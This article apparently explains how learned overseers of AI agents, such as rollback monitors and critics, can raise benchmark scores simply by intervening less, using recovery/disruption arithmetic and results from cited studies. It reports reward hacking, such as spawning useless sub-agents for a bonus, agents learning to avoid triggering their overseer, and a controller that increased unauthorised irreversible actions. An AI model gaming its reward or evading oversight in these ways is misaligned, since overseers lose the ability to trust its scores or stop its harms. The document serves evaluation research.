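# Learned overseers that score well by suppressing their own interventions

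## What a learned overseer does and how its effect is counted

A learned overseer is a controller that watches another system and may change what that system does, following a rule that comes from training or that keeps adjusting to data. The watched system, called the supervised agent, may be a language model with access to software tools, a robot, or a physical process such as an electricity grid. Engineers add overseers because agents tend to go wrong partway through long tasks, for example by repeating a step that did not work or losing track of the goal, and a timely correction might save the task. But an overseer can also spoil work that was going well. An overseer that spoils more tasks than it saves can easily raise its score by no longer intervening, and an evaluator who sees only the higher score cannot tell this from better judgement.

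A language-model agent might manage a user's calendar and bookings. It reads the task, chooses an action such as a search or a change to a booking, receives the result and chooses again, until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps. A second model, the monitor, reads the history after each action and estimates the chance that the task will fail. If the estimate passes a threshold, the monitor orders a rollback, in which the software restores the environment to its state before the last action and lets the agent try again. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) built a monitor of this kind and set its threshold at a 60% predicted chance of failure. In oversight terms, the monitor is the overseer, each rollback is an intervention, and each point at which the monitor could order one is a decision point. The intervention rate is the share of decision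 points at which the overseer intervenes.

Besides rolling back an action, an overseer can intervene more mildly by letting it stand and adding a warning to the text the agent reads next. A stricter intervention is to block the action before it runs. The monitor in *StepSafe* (2026) judges each proposed action at that point, which matters for actions that software can't undo, such as making a payment or sending an email. The overseer may also hand the task to a stronger agent or end it. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists such actions along with "continue", which leaves the agent alone and is always available.

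An overseer that always chooses "continue" is the null policy, and its score is the score of the agent working alone. Power-grid researchers have long used such a baseline. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the Do-Nothing Agent, which changes nothing in the network and scores exactly 0 under the rules of L2RPN, a competition in running simulated grids. A controller with a negative score has therefore done worse than no controller. For language-model agents, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) call this baseline unmodified execution in *From Uncertainty to Action*. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, their agent built on the model Gemma-4-31B completes 69.0% of the tasks alone, so an overseer helps that agent only if it raises this figure.

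### How an overseer learns

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. The learner has a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. It tries actions, receives a reward (a number that grades the result), and shifts its policy towards actions that led to higher rewards, without being shown the right answer. Training strengthens any change in behaviour that raises the reward, whether or not the designer intended it.

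*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) describes Caddie, an overseer that is a small language model and writes advice for an agent in mid-task. During training, the agent works up to a randomly chosen step. Caddie then writes 16 alternative pieces of advice for that step, and the agent finishes the task once with each. The reward for each piece of advice is the agent's final result. Training changes only Caddie, making it more likely to write advice that did better than the group's average and less likely to write advice that did worse. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, the agent answered 21.6% of questions correctly without advice and 46.9% with it.

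A trained overseer can help in one setting but not in another. Polezhaev and colleagues tested the critic from that experiment on six new pairings of agent and benchmark. It raised average success in five. In the sixth, a larger agent on a web-search benchmark, success fell from 48.8% to 44.5%, though the drop is only slightly larger than its standard error.

Caddie learned what to write but not when to write it. A random draw set the timing during training, and in normal use the agent asks for advice, so Caddie could never try staying silent. The rollback monitor, by contrast, may do nothing at any decision point. The auditor in *AgentForesight* (2026) also has this option, since reinforcement learning trained it to choose between "continue" and "alarm" at each step of a multi-agent task. Its reward depends on how well it identifies the error, the step and the agent responsible, while Caddie's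 depends only on how the task ended. A rollback monitor could be trained with either kind of reward, and with either it could learn to do nothing through trial and error.

An adaptive controller learns while it runs. In the textbook example, an aircraft grows lighter as it burns fuel, and the controller keeps adjusting its gain, the factor that turns an error into a correction, to suit the lower weight. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) contrasts the usual reinforcement learner, which can practise in a simulator without limit, with an adaptive controller, which gets a single run and has to do well from early on. Annaswamy, in *Adaptive Control and Intersections with Reinforcement Learning*, adds that adaptive control suits systems whose structure engineers already know, and that it offers strict guarantees of stability there. Reinforcement learning covers a broader class of systems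 and more complex tasks.

The setting to adjust in an overseer is often its threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) argues for the simplest arrangement, a single threshold that the developer calibrates before deployment and then leaves alone, but a fixed threshold cannot respond when conditions change. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) gives an example from a question-answering system that returns a set of candidate answers out of ten and aims to leave out the right one no more than 10% of the time. After a harmful shift towards philosophy questions, a fixed threshold missed the right answer 48.6% of the time, while a method that kept readjusting its threshold missed it 10.7% of the time. However, an adaptive rule can hold its target and still be of little use to the person reading its output. In this case, the adaptive method's sets averaged 8.9 of the ten options, so they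 ruled out hardly anything.

In the calendar example, the threshold might rise from 60% to 90% after a series of bad rollbacks. The monitor would then intervene less often, although its estimates of failure would be no better than before.

### The two-by-two table

An evaluator measures an overseer's effect on an agent's results by running the agent alone on N tasks, then running it on the same N tasks with the overseer present. Each task falls into one of four cells, which Vasudev and colleagues label as follows.

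| | Fails with the overseer | Succeeds with the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails alone** | A | C (recovery) |
| **Succeeds alone** | B (disruption) | D |

Three rates summarise the table:

- p = (A + C) / N is the agent's failure rate when it works alone.
- r = C / (A + C) is the recovery rate: of the tasks that the agent fails alone, the share that succeed with the overseer present.
- d = B / (B + D) is the disruption rate: of the tasks that the agent completes alone, the share that fail with the overseer present.

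The last two rates have different denominators. If an agent rarely fails, there are few tasks to recover and many to disrupt, so equal values of r and d do not mean equal numbers of tasks. Both rates also depend on both how often and how well the overseer intervenes. An overseer that intervenes in only a tenth of the failing tasks cannot have a recovery rate much above 10%, however good its rollbacks are.

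The change in success follows from the cells. Alone, the agent completes B + D tasks. With the overseer it completes C + D. The D tasks cancel, which leaves a change of (C − B) / N. Since the agent fails pN tasks alone, the recoveries number C = r·p·N. It completes (1 − p)N alone, so the disruptions number B = d·(1 − p)·N. Substituting these and dividing by N gives

change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d

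The overseer helps when this is positive, that is, when p·r exceeds (1 − p)·d. Collecting the terms in p turns the condition into

p > d / (r + d)

The right-hand side is the break-even failure rate, which depends only on the ratio of d to r. If the two are equal, the overseer improves success only when the agent fails more than half its tasks; if d is three times r, the agent has to fail more than three quarters of them. For fixed r and d, the change in success rises linearly with the failure rate, from −d for an agent that never fails to +r for one that always does. This is why the same monitor can help a weak agent and hurt a strong one.

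This measure counts only finished tasks. Zhang and colleagues also subtract a penalty for each intervention and each extra step, so an overseer that rescues as many runs as it ruins can still have a negative net effect. Li and colleagues instead measure the change in a score between 0 and 1, which allows for partial credit. The asymmetry remains, because an intervention on a run that already has full marks can only leave the score unchanged or lower it.

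Tasks can also move from one cell to another by chance, without any help from the overseer, because a language-model agent seldom does the same thing twice. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration, and the spread remained at temperature 0, the setting that in theory removes randomness from the model's choice of words. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) notes that two runs of one web agent can have nearly equal success rates and still disagree on many individual tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that one of their agents solves 15.5% of tasks in all of five attempts and 52.9% in at least one, so on more than a third of the tasks it succeeds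 in some attempts and fails in others.

The null policy would show many "recoveries" and "disruptions" if tested on such an agent. Two runs of the agent alone are interchangeable, so these cancel on average and the change in success is near zero over enough tasks. Adding tasks does not remove the error from r and d separately. Filling in the table from two runs of the agent alone shows how many recoveries and disruptions to expect from chance, and repeating every task reduces the error further (Polezhaev and colleagues used eight runs).

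### Eight points from doing nothing

Now leave chance aside and put numbers in. The calendar agent fails 30% of its tasks alone. The monitor recovers a fifth of those failures and disrupts a fifth of the successes: p = 0.30, r = 0.20, d = 0.20. That sounds like an even trade. Yet out of 1,000 tasks the monitor saves 60 of the 300 that would have failed and ruins 140 of the 700 that would have succeeded:

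0.30 × 0.20 − 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.06 − 0.14 = −0.08

Success falls by 8 points, from 70% to 62%. The break-even failure rate is 0.20 / 0.40, or 50%, and this agent fails only 30% of the time. Vasudev and colleagues measured similar rates over two benchmarks for an agent built on the model Qwen-3-8B, with a recovery rate of 0.17 and a disruption rate of 0.22.

Suppose the engineers train this monitor further and it stops intervening as a result. It no longer recovers or disrupts anything, so r and d are both 0. The engineers measure progress against the earlier version, which is the reference overseer.

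| Of 1,000 tasks | Reference overseer | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Fail alone and with the overseer | 240 | 300 |
| Recoveries | 60 | 0 |
| Disruptions | 140 | 0 |
| Succeed alone and with the overseer | 560 | 700 |
| Success rate with the overseer | 62% | 70% |

By going silent, the monitor raises the success rate by 8 points, to 70%. The 60 tasks that it used to save now fail again, but the success rate doesn't show this loss because the monitor also no longer ruins 140 others. The monitor could have raised the score without going fully silent or learning which of its rollbacks were good, since halving both its recoveries and its disruptions would have brought success to 66%. A monitor that kept all 60 recoveries and cut its disruptions from 140 to 60 would also reach 70%.

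The new version scores 8 points better than the reference overseer but the same as the null policy, because it has become the null policy. Whether the overseer has improved therefore depends on which baseline is used.

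## Degenerate suppression, selective intervention and justified restraint

Three terms help describe what happened when the monitor stopped intervening. V is the expected score an agent reaches under a given overseer.

- *Degenerate suppression*: a learned overseer beats its reference overseer by intervening less, while the interventions it still makes add nothing over the null policy. In symbols, V(learned) > V(reference), but V(learned) ≤ V(null).
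- *Selective intervention*: the overseer intervenes less often but keeps the interventions that help, so that it beats the null policy, and V(learned) > V(null).
- *Justified restraint*: the overseer does not intervene because no available intervention would help in the states that matter. V(null) is then at least as high as the score of any overseer that engineers could build from the same interventions and the same information.

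Degenerate suppression can improve on a reference overseer only if the reference harms the agent, scoring worse than the null policy, because a degenerate overseer scores no better than the null policy itself. If the reference already helped the agent and the learned overseer scores higher still, degenerate suppression cannot explain the gain.

### Three replacements for one overseer

The agent again completes 700 of 1,000 tasks alone and 620 with the reference overseer. Three teams each replace that overseer with a different one. Overseer A never intervenes. Overseer B intervenes far less often than the reference and at well-chosen times, recovering 55 tasks and disrupting 15. Overseer C intervenes at random, a tenth as often as the reference, recovering 6 tasks and disrupting 14.

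| Overseer | Recoveries | Disruptions | Tasks completed | Gain over reference | Null − reference | Learned − null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60 | 140 | 620 | | | |
| A | 0 | 0 | 700 | +80 | +80 | 0 |
| B | 55 | 15 | 740 | +120 | +80 | +40 |
| C | 6 | 14 | 692 | +72 | +80 | −8 |

All three teams can report an improvement, but only overseer B helps the agent do better than it would alone. Overseers A and C both meet the definition of degenerate suppression, and the agent would do even better without overseer C.

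The last two columns split each gain in two:

V(learned) − V(reference) = [V(null) − V(reference)] + [V(learned) − V(null)]

The null score cancels, so the identity always holds. The first bracket is the harm that the reference overseer was doing. It is 80 tasks for every replacement, and deleting the overseer without replacing it also gains those 80 tasks. The second bracket is the new overseer's contribution, which is its recoveries minus its disruptions.

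Overseer C cannot make its second bracket positive, however rarely it intervenes, because dropping interventions at random reduces recoveries and disruptions in the same proportion. If it keeps a share k of the reference's interventions, and no task has more than one, the agent completes 80 × k fewer tasks than it would alone. The score rises towards 700 as k falls but never exceeds it. The break-even failure rate stays at 50%, because r and d have both dropped from 20% to 2%. For overseer B, with r at 18.3% and d at 2.1%, the break-even rate is about 10.5%, so B would help even an agent that failed only one task in eight.

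The same split applies to published results. *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes SURE-Act, a controller for agents in ToolSandbox, a benchmark with simulated users and software tools. At each decision point, the controller can override the agent's choice of the next kind of step, which can be a question to the user, a lookup, a reversible change or an irreversible one. When the controller stayed on for the whole task, it overrode 93% of decision points and lowered the benchmark score by 0.071 compared with the agent alone. With an added rule that permanently returns control to the agent once the controller has proposed the same kind of step three times in a row, the override rate fell to 23% and the score rose to 0.034 above the agent alone.

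That is a gain of 0.105 over the always-on controller, and two thirds of it comes from removing the harm done by its interventions. The remaining third could count as help, but the evidence for it is weaker. When Liu and colleagues recomputed the effect one family of related tasks at a time and resampled the families, they got 0.030, with a 95% interval from −0.019 to 0.080. The controller may well help on new kinds of tasks, but these results do not establish that it does.

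### Why fewer disruptions prove little

An evaluator could also explain a gain by counting recoveries and disruptions. People who train language models to revise their own answers often do this. *S²R* (2025) defines an incorrect-to-correct rate and a correct-to-incorrect rate, which are the same fractions as r and d but use the model's first answer as the baseline instead of the agent working alone.

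In flows, the gain over the reference is the number of disruptions avoided minus the number of recoveries lost:

- Overseer A avoids 140 disruptions and loses 60 recoveries, a gain of 80.
- Overseer B avoids 125 disruptions and loses 5 recoveries, a gain of 120.
- Overseer C avoids 126 disruptions and loses 54 recoveries, a gain of 72.

On this count, overseer B's whole gain comes from causing fewer disruptions, since it recovers slightly fewer tasks than the reference did. It has still learned to do more than avoid disruptions, because it recovers 55 tasks and disrupts only 15. The number of disruptions avoided does not distinguish it from overseer C, which acts at random and avoids one more.

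An overseer that intervenes on fewer tasks will seldom recover more of them, so almost any improvement it makes has to come from fewer disruptions, whether it dropped interventions by good judgement or at random. To show that an overseer lacks judgement, an evaluator has to examine the interventions that remain. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) reports a real counterpart to overseer B. After fine-tuning, the model's revisions made correct answers wrong on 3.6% of maths problems, down from 15.8%, and made wrong answers correct on 5.4%, up from 4.6%. Nearly all of that gain comes from fewer disruptions, but the model's revisions now do slightly more good than harm.

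Comparison with the null policy can miss improvement in an overseer. The monitor that keeps all 60 recoveries and cuts its disruptions from 140 to 60 ends at 700, level with overseer A, so it meets the definition of degenerate suppression even though it has learned to leave 80 good runs alone. Its break-even failure rate has fallen from 50% to 30%, which is exactly this agent's failure rate, so it would help an agent that failed a little more often. The definition is based on an overseer's value to the agent it watches, and an overseer can get better at telling tasks apart before it adds any value. Comparison with a rate-matched control, a policy that intervenes just as often but without judgement, can reveal this progress.

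### When doing nothing is right

Overseer A's silence looks the same whether or not it is the right policy. On these 1,000 tasks it is a mistake, because overseer B shows that 40 more successes were possible. But silence would be the best possible policy if rollback were the only intervention available and nothing in the agent's history distinguished the runs that a rollback saves from the runs that it spoils.

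The gain over the reference would still come entirely from removing the harm that interventions caused. "Degenerate suppression" describes the source of a gain, and "justified restraint" describes whether a better option was available, so both can apply to the same overseer. Its engineers would then be right to let it stop intervening, but wrong to say it had learned to judge when to intervene.

Vasudev and colleagues found a likely case of justified restraint. They tested their rollback monitor at six thresholds, from 40% to 90%, on an agent built on Qwen-3-8B. The agent answered 100 HotPotQA questions, which require combining several facts. It got 57% right alone and between 43% and 54% with the monitor, depending on the threshold. The 3-point shortfall at the best threshold could be chance, since the researchers estimated that the smallest effect they could detect on this benchmark was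 about 5 points, even with three runs of every question. The results therefore do not prove that every threshold does harm, but they give no reason to deploy any of them.

Whether an intervention "would help" depends on what the overseer can know. Vasudev and colleagues also estimated that a monitor with perfect foresight, rolling back actions only in runs that were going to fail, would raise the success rate to 64.7%. Some of those rescues must be luck, but the result suggests that useful rollbacks exist and that the real monitor could not identify them.

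The definition can account for this through intervention value, which is the expected outcome if the overseer intervenes in a state minus the expected outcome if it lets the agent continue. Restraint is justified when this value, averaged over situations the overseer cannot tell apart, is never above zero. A more accurate monitor or a less disruptive intervention can therefore make restraint unjustified. Anyone who claims that restraint is justified should provide evidence about the alternatives, such as which interventions the engineers tried and at which thresholds, because the overseer's inaction is not evidence about them.

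A low intervention rate does not in itself indicate degenerate suppression. Suppose that a cautious overseer, D, intervenes only when it is nearly certain, and so recovers 20 tasks and disrupts 2. The agent then completes 718 tasks, 22 fewer than with overseer B but 18 more than alone.

A monitor that intervenes less does rescue fewer failing runs. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household chores, the Qwen agent completes only 5.8% of tasks alone. With the monitor's warnings, it completed 8.6%. After Vasudev and colleagues corrected the monitor's overconfidence, the monitor intervened less and the agent completed 7.8%. That difference is too small to rely on with 202 tasks, but one would expect a drop when the agent usually fails alone, because warnings can disrupt few runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

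### Reward hacking, lazy agents and a missing name

In reward hacking, a learner earns reward in a way its designers did not want, so its reward rises without the intended result. Overseer A need not be an example. If its reward is task success, 80 more tasks per thousand succeed than under the reference, and users are better off. The mistake is in what someone concludes from the score. Suppression is also reward hacking when the reward omits a harm the overseer was meant to prevent, because the overseer then earns reward by staying silent while the harm grows.

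Reward hacking can also produce too much activity. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes "pseudo-parallelism", in which a coordinating model collects a bonus for running things in parallel by starting sub-agents that do no useful work.

A policy that always takes the same action may be intervening every time. Liu and colleagues trained further controllers on the retail and airline tasks of a second benchmark, and these controllers chose to hand the task over at all 6,771 test decisions because their training labels were flawed. To label an action, the researchers forced the agent to take it, let the episode run for a fixed number of turns and then graded the episode with the benchmark. But the benchmark gives zero to any episode that stops before the agent or the user ends it. Handing over was the only action that ended the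 episode by itself, so it was the only one that could score above zero, and the controllers learned to choose it. Liu and colleagues note that the result therefore doesn't show whether such controllers can choose well on these tasks.

The literature has no settled name for degenerate suppression, so the term here is only descriptive. The nearest established term is "lazy agent", which *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever et al., 2017) uses in describing two agents that learn from one shared reward. Once one agent has found a useful policy, the other's trial and error disrupts it and lowers the reward for both, which discourages the second agent from learning. In the paper's example, the weaker player in a two-player football team learns not to shoot. An overseer whose clumsy interventions spoil a competent agent's work is in much the same position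 as the weaker player.

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) counts an agent as lazy if the team does just as well when that agent is disabled. For an overseer, this test is the comparison with the null policy. But an agent can be lazy by this definition without having done harm earlier and without its idleness looking like progress, and those are the features that make a silent overseer misleading.

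The supervised model, rather than the overseer, may be the one that stops contributing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, trained two language models together, one to plan and monitor progress and the other to carry out the reasoning. During training, the reasoning model began contributing little, often returning blanks or copying the monitoring model's output. Accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, so in this case the laziness did not come with a better score.

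Two other labels nearly fit. Kumar and colleagues use "behavior collapse" for a model that is trained to correct itself but learns to leave its first answer mostly unchanged, though that model is correcting its own answers rather than another model's. *Orchestration Traces* classes free-riding agents as a form of reward hacking, which does not describe overseer A when its reward is sound.

### From a higher score to better oversight

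When an overseer's score rises while its interventions fall, it is tempting to conclude that it has become a better overseer. Yet the two can go together without any gain in judgement. Across nine decision rules that Liu and colleagues compared, the intervention rate and the score had a correlation of −0.77, so the rules that intervened less tended to score higher. The conclusion follows only with further premises:

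The score rose while interventions fell.

1. The comparison is with the right alternative.
2. The remaining interventions are well placed.
3. The score contains the harms that the overseer exists to prevent.
4. The supervised agent stayed the same.

Therefore oversight improved.

If one of the premises is false, oversight may still have improved, but the score no longer shows it.

The right alternative for comparison is at least the agent working alone on the same tasks. By that standard, Premise 1 rules out overseers A and C, whose gains come only from avoiding harm that the reference overseer did. The standard can be higher when oversight takes a lot of compute. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that running the agent twice and always keeping the better answer would raise success on HotPotQA from 57% to 68%, more than their monitor achieves with perfect foresight. No real selector would choose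 perfectly, but an overseer that uses as much compute as a second run should still improve results more than a second run can.

An overseer with little judgement can still beat the null policy when the agent nearly always fails, because there are few successes to disrupt. In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Vasudev and colleagues estimated that intervening recovered about 12% of the tasks the agent would have failed and disrupted about 56% of those it would have completed. Rollback still raised success by 4.7 percentage points, because the agent alone failed 89% of the tasks. Premise 2 rules out gains that an overseer could match by intervening at random moments. SURE-Act has not yet met this premise, because Liu and colleagues could not show that it beats a fixed schedule with nearly the same override rate.

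Premise 3 rules out a score that rises because it doesn't measure what the missing interventions used to prevent. Suppose that in 10 of the 700 tasks the calendar agent completes alone, it also pays a deposit the user never approved, and that the reference overseer used to block nine of those payments. A score that counts completed bookings ranks overseer A above the reference and does not count the nine payments.

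Even a score that includes the harm may give it too little weight. ToolSandbox's score drops to zero on any task with a critical error, which covers irreversible actions taken without the required authorisation. In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, the controller with the hand-back rule raised the rate of critical errors by 0.022 over the agent alone, but its score still rose because it made enough extra progress on other tasks. The rules that lowered the score all produced fewer critical errors than the agent alone. Someone who installed the overseer mainly to stop unauthorised actions might well rank these rules the other way round, and Liu and colleagues say that theirs is not a safety result.

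A change in the agent can produce the same pattern of higher scores and fewer interventions, even if the overseer stays the same. Suppose that engineers swap in an agent that completes 760 of the 1,000 tasks alone and keep the reference overseer, with r and d still at 20%. The overseer now recovers 48 tasks and disrupts 152, so successes rise from 620 to 656. If it intervenes when it predicts failure, it will probably also intervene less, because there are fewer failures to predict. Premise 4 rules out this case. It also rules out the case where an agent learns to avoid triggering the overseer, which *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) treats mathematically.

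## How interventions harm the agent they are meant to help

Degenerate suppression requires a reference overseer that does more harm than good, and engineers can easily build one by accident. Experiments by Vasudev and colleagues show that an overseer can predict failures accurately and still be unable to prevent them. Engineers tend to concentrate on prediction anyway, because a correction seems worthwhile whenever the agent is about to go wrong.

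### An accurate critic and a worse agent

Their monitor estimates the risk of failure with a critic, a 0.6-billion-parameter language model. The researchers trained it on 7,636 steps from runs on HotPotQA and on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks such as web research, and labelled each run by whether it succeeded. On tasks outside its training data, the critic reached an AUROC of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the probability that the critic assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failing example than to a randomly chosen successful one.

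With the threshold at 60%, the monitor could intervene up to three times per task, and the agent had 15 actions to finish. The four variants of the monitor used either rollbacks or warnings, and either the critic's raw estimates or estimates rescaled to correct its overconfidence. The table gives success rates for agents built on three models, averaged over two or three runs.

| Benchmark | Agent | Alone | With the critic (worst to best variant) |
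|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7% to 54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7% to 70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7% to 38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9% to 14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% to 31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2% to 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9% to 8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4% to 15.8% |
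| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3% to 16.6% |

On HotPotQA and GAIA, no variant beat the agent working alone. The MiniMax agent's scores fell the most, by about 26 points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA even with the best variant. Many of the smaller losses could be due to chance, particularly on GAIA, where 30 tasks are too few to detect a change of less than about 12 points.

The clearest gain came from warnings based on the raw estimates, which improved the Qwen agent's result on ALFWorld by 2.8 points (p = 0.014). The test was one-sided, so it looked only for improvement. The paper's reporting rules suggest that the p-value is also uncorrected for testing four variants. If so, the correction would raise it to 0.056. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as evidence of the effect's direction rather than a precise estimate of its size.

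Better prediction would not have helped much. A critic with 14 billion parameters did no better than the small one, reaching an AUROC of 0.93 at most. The researchers estimated that even perfect foresight would raise HotPotQA scores by 7.7 points for Qwen and by only 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax, whereas the real critic lowered MiniMax's score by about 26. The critic had learned to predict which runs tend to fail, which is different from predicting which runs a rollback would save.

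### How a sound run goes wrong

One HotPotQA question asks for a Cantonese slang term that can mean "ghost man" and also refers to Westerners. The Qwen agent answered "Gweilo" at once when working alone. With the monitor present, the monitor intervened three times, and the agent began to doubt itself and answered in Chinese characters, which the benchmark marked wrong. A rollback undoes the last action as if it were a mistake. If the action was right, the agent has to repeat it and risk another rollback, or try something worse.

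Vasudev and colleagues traced all the tasks lost on HotPotQA to interventions in the first two steps, on questions that the agent alone would have answered almost immediately. When the monitor could act only after step 5, the Qwen agent scored 53.0% on HotPotQA, close to the best result with the critic. On ALFWorld, however, the same restriction removed the benefit of intervening. Late warnings left success at 5.8%, the same as the agent alone, and late rollbacks lowered it to 4.3%. Early interventions may be the only useful ones when the agent usually starts badly, even though they do harm when it usually starts well.

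A warning can lead an agent into a mistake even though it doesn't undo any of the agent's work. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing tool that warns a shopping agent whenever its actions leave the web page unchanged. In one task, the warning stopped the agent from repeating useless searches. In another, the agent was correctly selecting product options, which didn't change the page. After the warning, it left the page, lost its selections and bought the item without them.

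*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such prompts on ALFWorld by running an agent from the same point with and without a request to reconsider its plan. When the agent's information was correct, the request lowered success by 14.9 points over 67 tasks. A "refresh", which fetches the current observation again, lowered it by 9.0 points. The researchers also gave the agent an out-of-date observation and intervened four actions later. In that test, a refresh raised success by 13.4 points, but a request to replan raised it by only 1.5, which could easily be chance. The harm from an unneeded refresh is less certain than the 9.0-point drop suggests. In another set of 106 tasks the drop was 3.8 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 9.4 to a gain of 0.9, and in a third set of 100 there was no change on average.

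Part of the explanation may be how language models respond to criticism. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told each model what a second, fictitious model had answered and how accurate it was. The models gave more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed, and departed from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. But seeing their first answer made them less likely to change it. The main model tested changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden. An agent normally sees its own history, so the two tendencies have opposing effects, and an experiment on single questions cannot show which is stronger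 in a long task.

Better-written warnings do not reliably prevent this harm. Vasudev and colleagues replaced the generic warning with an explanation that the agent's own model wrote for the situation. Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it achieved alone. MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

Interventions also use up the agent's limited number of steps. When asked which star of the sitcom "Roseanne" appears in the film "Scream 2", the Qwen agent had the correct answer straight away. The monitor intervened, so the agent started a search, and the search triggered another intervention. This continued until the agent ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax on HotPotQA, the share of questions left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. That increase is larger than the fall in success, so the agent would have got some of those questions wrong anyway.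 The section "Experiments in which overseers gained by acting less" describes a governor whose blocks lead to more blocks in a similar way.

### A pilot on 50 tasks

The harm depends so much on the agent that Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot before deployment. In the pilot, engineers run the agent on about 50 tasks with and without the overseer and fill in the two-by-two table. They deploy the overseer only if the agent's failure rate exceeds the break-even rate by a safety margin.

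For the ALFWorld pilot described earlier, with r at about 12% and d at about 56%, the calculation is

break-even rate = 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) ≈ 82%

The Qwen agent alone failed about 89% of the tasks, which is above 82%, so the test predicts that the overseer will help. With an unrounded failure rate of 89.3%, the same rates give the pilot's gain of 4.7 points:

0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 ≈ 0.107 − 0.060 = 0.047

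In the full evaluation of 202 tasks, the best rollback variant gained 2.1 points and the best warning variant gained 2.8. The pilot therefore showed the correct direction of the effect but overestimated its size.

Its margin was also smaller than it looks. The percentages are consistent with a pilot that ran each task three times and in which the agent alone succeeded in 16 of 150 runs, so the estimate of d would be based on only those 16 runs. If the true recovery rate were 7% instead of 12%, which is possible with a sample this small, the break-even rate would be 89% and the predicted gain would disappear.

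Chance also inflates both r and d. If two runs of the agent alone are compared, the formula gives, on average, a break-even rate equal to the agent's failure rate. Random changes between runs therefore pull the estimate towards that rate, 89%, and make the decision look closer than it is.

The pilot is better suited to ruling out severe harm. A loss like MiniMax's on HotPotQA would be about 13 tasks in 50, which is hard to miss, while a gain or loss of 3 points would be one or two tasks. Vasudev and colleagues likewise see the pilot's main use as identifying when not to intervene. They also warn against estimating d on one kind of task and applying it to another.

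The formula should also account for the losses on HotPotQA and GAIA, but it does not when applied to the pooled counts published for those benchmarks. In these counts, Qwen has 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions, which would be a net gain, but its success rate fell on both benchmarks. MiniMax has 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions, which would leave its success rate almost unchanged. The measured success rates are therefore better evidence of harm than the pooled values of r and d.

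### What an optimiser would find

Suppose an optimiser, a procedure that searches for the highest score, could choose the rule the monitor uses to decide when to roll back an action. Vasudev and colleagues compared several such rules on HotPotQA with the Qwen agent.

| Rule for intervening | Success |
|---|---|
| No critic | 57.0% |
| At random, on 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At random, on 50% of steps | 41.7% |
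| As often as the critic, without its judgement | 49.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| Critic, threshold 0.6 | 51.0% |
| Critic, threshold 0.7 | 54.0% |

An optimiser that maximises only success would remove the critic. Under the random rules, success rises from 41.7% to 48.3% to 57.0% as the share of interrupted steps falls from a half to a fifth to none, so an optimiser that could adjust only this share would reduce it to zero.

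The critic may have some judgement, but the agent still did worse with it than alone. The rate-matched control, which intervened at the same rate without judgement, scored 49.0%, 8 points below the agent alone. At a threshold of 0.6, the critic scored 2 points higher than the control, or nearly 6 points higher if one uses the 54.7% that the same setting averaged over three runs in the main experiment.

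A high enough threshold turns the monitor into the null policy, because the critic's estimate never reaches it. One would therefore expect the score to climb towards 57% as the threshold rises, without passing it. The results at the six thresholds support only part of this:

| Threshold | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 43% | 51% | 54% | 52% | 48% |

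None of these results would reward an optimiser for keeping the critic, but the agent's score does not rise steadily with the threshold. At 0.9, where the critic should intervene least, the agent scored 9 points lower than it did without the critic. Vasudev and colleagues attribute the poor results at high thresholds to occasional false alarms, but this does not explain why fewer interventions did more damage at 0.9 than at 0.7. Chance is a plausible explanation, since the same threshold of 0.6 produced scores of both 51% and 54.7%. An optimiser that moved the threshold in small steps and took these scores at face value might stop at 0.7 and never reach the point where the critic stops intervening.

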